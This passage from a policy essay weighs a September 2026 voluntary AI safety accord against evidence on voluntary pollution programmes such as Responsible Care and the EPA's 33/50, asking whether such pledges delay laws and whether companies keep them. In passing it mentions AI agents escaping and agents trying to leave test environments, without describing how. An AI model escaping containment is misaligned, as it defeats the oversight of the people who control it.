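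CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. Johnson instead appeared beside Trump and the executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he pledged "steady hands" and no legislation. He told reporters that technological progress had made a House AI task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive. He could have given both reasons without the accord, but the accord made inaction in Congress look like part of a plan.

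So the bill would almost certainly have failed even without the accord. The accord did replace legislation in one sense, because the administration could cite it when asked what it was doing about the break-ins. Duball describes it as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law.

### Do pledges delay laws?

Axios warned in 2023 that Congress could use the first White House commitments as a reason to delay legislation, while The New York Times doubted that they would have much effect. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety since. That fits the warning, but it fits equally well with a divided Congress that would have passed nothing anyway, so we can't tell whether the commitments delayed legislation.

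The argument is strongest when a law would otherwise be close to passing. To use invented figures, if a federal safety law had a 4% chance of passing in the last three months of 2026 and the accord halved it, the chance fell by 2 percentage points. If the next Congress has a 30% chance of passing one, and the accord persuades enough members to wait that the chance falls by a fifth, the drop is 6 points. That is three times as large, even though the accord reduces the chance by a smaller proportion. Critics who concentrate on Warner's bill may therefore be overlooking a larger effect on the next Congress.

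The first of three good replies to this worry is that several signatories were asking for regulation. In June, OpenAI had called for a binding national framework with mandatory testing, which a company trying to avoid laws would be unlikely to ask for. But *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. A company can sincerely want "regulation" and still prefer a version that no other company or legislator is proposing. Such disagreement also delays laws, and would have done so without the accord.

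Another reply is that pledges can become drafts of laws, as the Seoul safety frameworks did in California's SB 53. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into "laws or regulations". A senator could now propose a bill requiring outside auditors and board committees, and the six companies would find it hard to call those measures unworkable. Illinois has already passed a law that will require the audits.

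But the accord's reference to future laws is too vague to help much. The signatories named no date or event that would show voluntary action had failed. If another agent escapes next spring, some could argue that it is time for a law and others that the four layers need longer to work, and nothing in the accord would settle the argument.

The last reply is that even an imperfect promise is better than nothing while Congress is deadlocked. That seems right, since Warner's bill would not have become law in September 2026 even without the accord, and a company that really appoints an outside auditor may prevent an accident. But this justifies only asking for the promise, not treating it as a settled answer, as Sacks did.

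#### How Biden and Sunak handled the same choice

The Biden administration also collected promises before it had a law, but it said what it planned to do next. In its July 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it would continue to take action. When eight more companies signed that September, it said it was developing an executive order and would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order the following month, but Congress never passed the legislation.

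Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, took a position between the two presidents. Shortly before the Bletchley summit in the autumn of 2023, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, arguing that a government should understand the technology before writing laws about it. In early 2024 his government accepted that binding rules would probably be needed eventually, but set no date. Sunak lost office that July, and British officials still have no legal power to inspect a model.

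Biden's case is the most useful for judging the accord, because he tied the promises to an executive order and issued it within months. The duties it imposed lasted only until his opponent took office. A president who ties pledges to an executive order makes a stronger commitment than one who doesn't, but only Congress could have made those duties last.

### What the signatories have done since

By early December 2026, just over two months after the signing, none of the six appears to have published an audit under the accord or announced that all four layers were in place. Two months is a short time to hire an auditor and form a board committee, so this isn't yet evidence of a broken promise. The accord sets no deadline, so it is hard to know when further delay would count as one.

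Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most, as far as outsiders can see. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

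These arrangements come close to the accord's third layer and are better in one respect, because the evaluators may publish. It's unclear how much the accord contributed to them. Both companies had worked with outside testers for years, and both were under heavy pressure over the summer's break-ins. The companies also signed the Paris Call in November, and Anthropic postponed training its next model, but neither step was among the accord's four layers. OpenAI's record since signing also includes California's lawsuit over conduct before the accord.

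Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable. They may have set up committees and hired auditors without saying so, which the accord allows. These four companies are the better test of whether the accord changed anyone's behaviour, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already moving in this direction. To find out, an official would have to ask the four for information they never promised to give.

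No public report shows the government checking any signatory's auditors or board committees. A natural body to follow up the accord would be the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The voluntary review under Trump's June executive order is separate and covers only a model's capacity for cyberattacks.

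### What the November elections changed

Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both houses in November by wide margins and will take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026). WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

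This changes the accord's value as evidence. Until now, nobody with legal authority over the six companies had shown interest in whether they carried out the accord. A committee chair with subpoena power can ask each company for its auditor's name, the auditor's findings and the minutes of its board committee. Asking for these takes little technical knowledge, and the companies would struggle to explain why they couldn't provide them. Congress could then use the four layers as a list of questions, which would make them matter more than they did as a promise to Trump.

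Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. When the majority changes hands, Cruz will lose his committee chair and Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, so Warner will no longer need unanimous consent to get a vote. He will still need 60 votes to end debate if Republicans resist. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, and he could cite the accord's six signatures as his reason for thinking that no law was necessary.

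## In other industries, have officials rewarded joining or performance?

American regulators and trade associations collected voluntary promises from polluting companies decades before anyone asked AI developers for them. Researchers could test those promises because factories had to report their pollution every year and officials kept inspection records. In the case with the best data, officials seem to have rewarded companies mostly for joining, although those companies may well have cut their pollution too.

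### Responsible Care: dirtier companies joined

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for American chemical companies, created Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

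Every member of the Association had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. The Association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

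King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

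They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year. Each plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate, and each company's score was the average across its plants. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

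Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected for their size and branch, belonged to a dirtier branch, or were large and had well-known names. King and Lenox suggest that heavy polluters have the most to gain from membership, because after an accident they can point to the programme as evidence that they were not negligent. For a signature to be good evidence of care, cleaner companies would have to be the ones more likely to join.

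Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a stricter method that removes fixed differences between companies. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few. The paper therefore gives good evidence that members improved no faster than others, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly, which King and Lenox call "weakly supported".

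The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The company-level estimates suggest that non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox give one possible reason, which is that the programme drew campaigners' attention towards the companies outside it. If so, members faced somewhat less scrutiny simply because they belonged.

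The study has several limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered matters, such as emergency planning, that emissions data don't measure. The company-level comparison explains less than 7% of the variation in improvement, since emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

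The industry responded partly by changing the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. Companies checked their own compliance throughout the years King and Lenox studied, so the study doesn't show whether the stricter version worked.

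### The 33/50 programme: fewer inspections for companies that joined

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. By 1995 the agency had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had accepted. Participants had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and more than 82% included specific targets. None of the targets were enforceable, and Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that companies were free to renege.

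The EPA said that joining was "enforcement neutral" and that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam (2008) tested this claim in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. They counted Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at each of 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. Enforcement actions ranged from notices of violation to criminal charges.

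They estimated that by 1995 a participant's plant received 37% fewer inspections than it would have if its owner had stayed out. Enforcement actions were 44% less likely. Companies seem to have expected such benefits, because those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

Participants might have had fewer inspections because they polluted less, so Innes and Sam adjusted for each plant's recent releases of the 17 chemicals. The 37% drop in inspections is the figure after that adjustment. The fall in releases reduced inspections by only a further 6.4%. On these figures, companies got most of the relief for taking part and a small share for measured reductions.

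#### How solid is the finding?

The raw inspection counts don't show the effect. The average number of inspections per plant rose by about 0.03 a year for both participants and non-participants. Innes and Sam explain that participants were much larger companies and inspectors were concentrating on large companies in those years, so participants' inspections ought to have risen faster. That is plausible, but it means the 37% depends on how well their model accounts for size and other differences. Another raw figure is more favourable to their finding. The share of participants' plants inspected at least once in a year fell from 32% to 30%, while the share for non-participants rose from 25% to 28%.

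Innes and Sam also infer the reward from the pattern of inspections. They offer no memo or interview showing that inspectors knew who had joined, and they mention that even a researcher needed some effort to get the list of participants. Inspectors might instead have noticed improvements that the data on 17 chemicals do not capture, such as better record-keeping. In that case, some of the apparent reward for joining was for conduct.

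Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused participants to cut their pollution. The EPA's totals show that participants' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, against 43% for other companies. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut participants' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They report that an earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the figure below 19%, and that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect vanished once they allowed for the general fall in emissions over time. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) returned to the question with data on individual plants and treated 33/50 as a programme that gave companies no specific incentive to join, whereas Innes and Sam's main finding is that it did.

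If participation cut pollution by anything like 45%, the EPA used its inspectors' time sensibly by inspecting participants less, and joining was a fair guide to performance. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, companies got fewer inspections just for submitting a plan.

The EPA later became more open about such exchanges. Its National Environmental Performance Track programme publicly offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of some water permits. The European Commission offers simpler supervision and fewer requests for information to companies that adhere to the EU code, which is closer to Performance Track than to 33/50.

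### Do good reputations open doors?

Officials can also reward a company by listening to it. Werner's *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (2015) tracked which companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, testified before Congress over 11 years. It measured each company's reputation by how socially responsible others perceived it to be.

Companies with better reputations got more access to policymakers, even after Werner controlled for their political activity and finances. The strength of this link depended on how politically active a company already was and on policymakers' party. Werner's explanation is that policymakers use reputation as a shortcut for telling companies apart, which is also how a credibility marker is used.

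This was not an experiment, so the link could have other causes. A skilled public affairs department, for example, might earn a company both a good reputation and an invitation to testify. A seat at a hearing is also a modest reward, because a committee may invite a company to criticise it.

*Is Virtue its Own Reward?*, a British study by Favotto, Kollman and McMillan, found a similar pattern. It compared the environmental, social and governance ratings of large FTSE 350 companies between 2010 and 2017 with how often they were invited to give evidence to parliamentary committees and how often they met government officials. Companies with higher ratings had more access. Whether a scandal affected access depended on whether the company was dealing with Parliament or with the government, so bad conduct did not reduce access everywhere. Van den Broek's *CSR Opens Political Doors* challenges the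 presumption that a good record simply leads to political access.

Werner's result would be reassuring if reputations tracked conduct closely, but the evidence on that is mixed. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* examined the ratings of KLD, then the most widely used, and found that its negative marks summarised a company's past environmental performance fairly well. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk*, compared the holdings of two large "responsible" investment funds, one of them based on a KLD index, with companies' records of breaking federal environmental and labour laws. They found barely any correlation, so a legislator could have learned almost nothing about whether a company obeyed those laws from its inclusion in such a fund.

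Werner's result is only a loose guide to how officials treat AI companies, because signing one set of commitments is much narrower than having a general reputation for responsibility.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws?

A company may value avoiding a new law more than any invitation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), later published in the *American Political Science Review*, tested whether voluntary programmes help companies avoid regulation. The researchers told voters, environmental activists and government officials, groups that often demand environmental rules, about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. They then measured how much government regulation each group wanted.

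Relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The result for activists is the most surprising, since one might expect them to recognise a weak pledge.

The researchers controlled what people read, so they can be more confident about cause and effect than Werner or King and Lenox could be. Their experiments are less informative about real politics, where legislators also hear from lobbyists, opponents and reporters, and have months to reconsider. An official who favors somewhat less regulation in a survey may still vote for a bill that adds regulation.

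Malhotra said in an account for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves. Consistent with this, Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join 33/50 if their plants were in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and where stricter rules were presumably a greater threat.

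*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* sets out the argument that replacing government regulation with self-regulation may sometimes leave society better off, because self-regulation can be cheaper to run. It adds that the benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort. However, people in the experiments reacted to a description of a programme and could not see whether the companies kept to it.

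If the finding holds for AI, it matters politically whether all the major companies sign. The 2023 White House commitments covered most of the leading American developers, so they could have lowered the demand for laws more than the September 2026 accord, which lacked Microsoft and Amazon. By refusing to sign the EU code, Meta may have helped advocates of strict enforcement of the AI Act, because no one could say the whole industry had signed. A summit host may reduce pressure for a law more by recruiting the last holdout than by getting ten small companies to sign. No one has run the experiment with AI commitments, though it would be cheap.

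### When do companies follow through?

Some companies keep voluntary promises, and Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tried to find out which. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Because a plant's commitment to police itself could be purely symbolic, they looked at whether plants that made one later improved their compliance.

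The legal environment made a large difference to whether plants followed through. They were more likely to do so when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Both conditions can hold at once, because a plant can expect frequent inspections without anyone having threatened it over a particular violation. A company that signs up to escape a specific penalty gets what it wanted on the day it signs, so it has less reason to follow through.

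Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful where organisations already want to behave well, but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their related work on companies that report their own violations reached a similar result. According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, self-policing can help companies with good records but is unlikely to improve those with bad ones.

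Plants chose whether to make a commitment, so those that committed under close scrutiny may have differed in other ways from those that committed under less scrutiny. But the finding about past compliance is useful even if it is only a correlation, because an official can use past conduct to predict whether a company will keep a promise without knowing why the two are linked.

Companies with recent enforcement actions were more likely to join the EPA's 33/50 programme. If those companies were also the least likely to follow through, the agency was relaxing its scrutiny of the participants that most needed it. This inference combines studies of two different programmes, so it is only a reason for caution.

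### What carries over to AI

The studies relied on data that nobody yet has for AI companies.

| | Pollution studies | AI commitments, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,500 in the Responsible Care study, 319 in the 33/50 study | 16 signed the White House commitments, 20 the Seoul commitments and 22 all or part of the EU code |
| Comparable companies that stayed out | More than 1,300 in the Responsible Care study | A handful, several of them Chinese |
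| Measure of performance | Pounds of toxic releases, weighted by toxicity | None agreed; most scores grade published documents |
| Data from before companies joined | Two or three years | Almost none |
| Official inspection records | Inspections and enforcement actions, plant by plant | The first formal requests under the AI Act date from August 2026 |

The small number of AI companies limits what statistics can show. By the standard rule of thumb, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 yearly observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between members and non-members of Responsible Care. Following ten AI signatories and ten comparable non-signatories for seven years would produce 70 observations in each group, enough to detect a gap only if it were about four times as large. Even this is optimistic, because seven observations of one company provide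 less information than one observation of each of seven companies. Officials therefore can't wait for a study like King and Lenox's to settle whether signing works and will have to examine companies one at a time.

Companies in a small industry may nevertheless be easier to hold to their commitments. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The Institute had few members, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely, and in the United States no federal regulator can order one to stop on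 safety grounds if it ignores the September accord. The EU is closer to the nuclear arrangement, because the European Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act.

Measurement is the hardest gap to close. Plants pollute continuously, so each has a new emissions figure every year, even when nothing goes wrong. King and Lenox measured emissions instead of accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about how well a company manages its plants. Serious AI incidents are even rarer in the published record, and a count of them would partly measure how hard each company looks for them. A developer that logs every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment would seem more dangerous than one that doesn't check, much as careful reporting may have made members of Responsible Care look dirtier. Laws that require incident reports, such as New York's from January 2027,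 will produce comparable numbers only if companies count incidents the same way.

If outsiders tested every company's models, the results would be closer to a measure like pounds of toxic releases. The tests would still miss much of what the commitments cover, such as who has access to a model's weights. The *AI Safety Index* can't serve as the missing measure either, since signatures count towards its grades.

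Short and Toffel's result is the easiest to apply because it only requires officials to keep records. AI regulators don't have years of past inspections to draw on, but they can start by recording whether a company published its safety framework on time, how long it took to answer a request, and whether the answer was complete.

Officials would also need to make their own records available. Innes and Sam could obtain the EPA's inspections and enforcement actions for each plant, which let them look for a reward that the agency said it wasn't giving. A similar test of the EU code would require the AI Office to publish which companies it has questioned.
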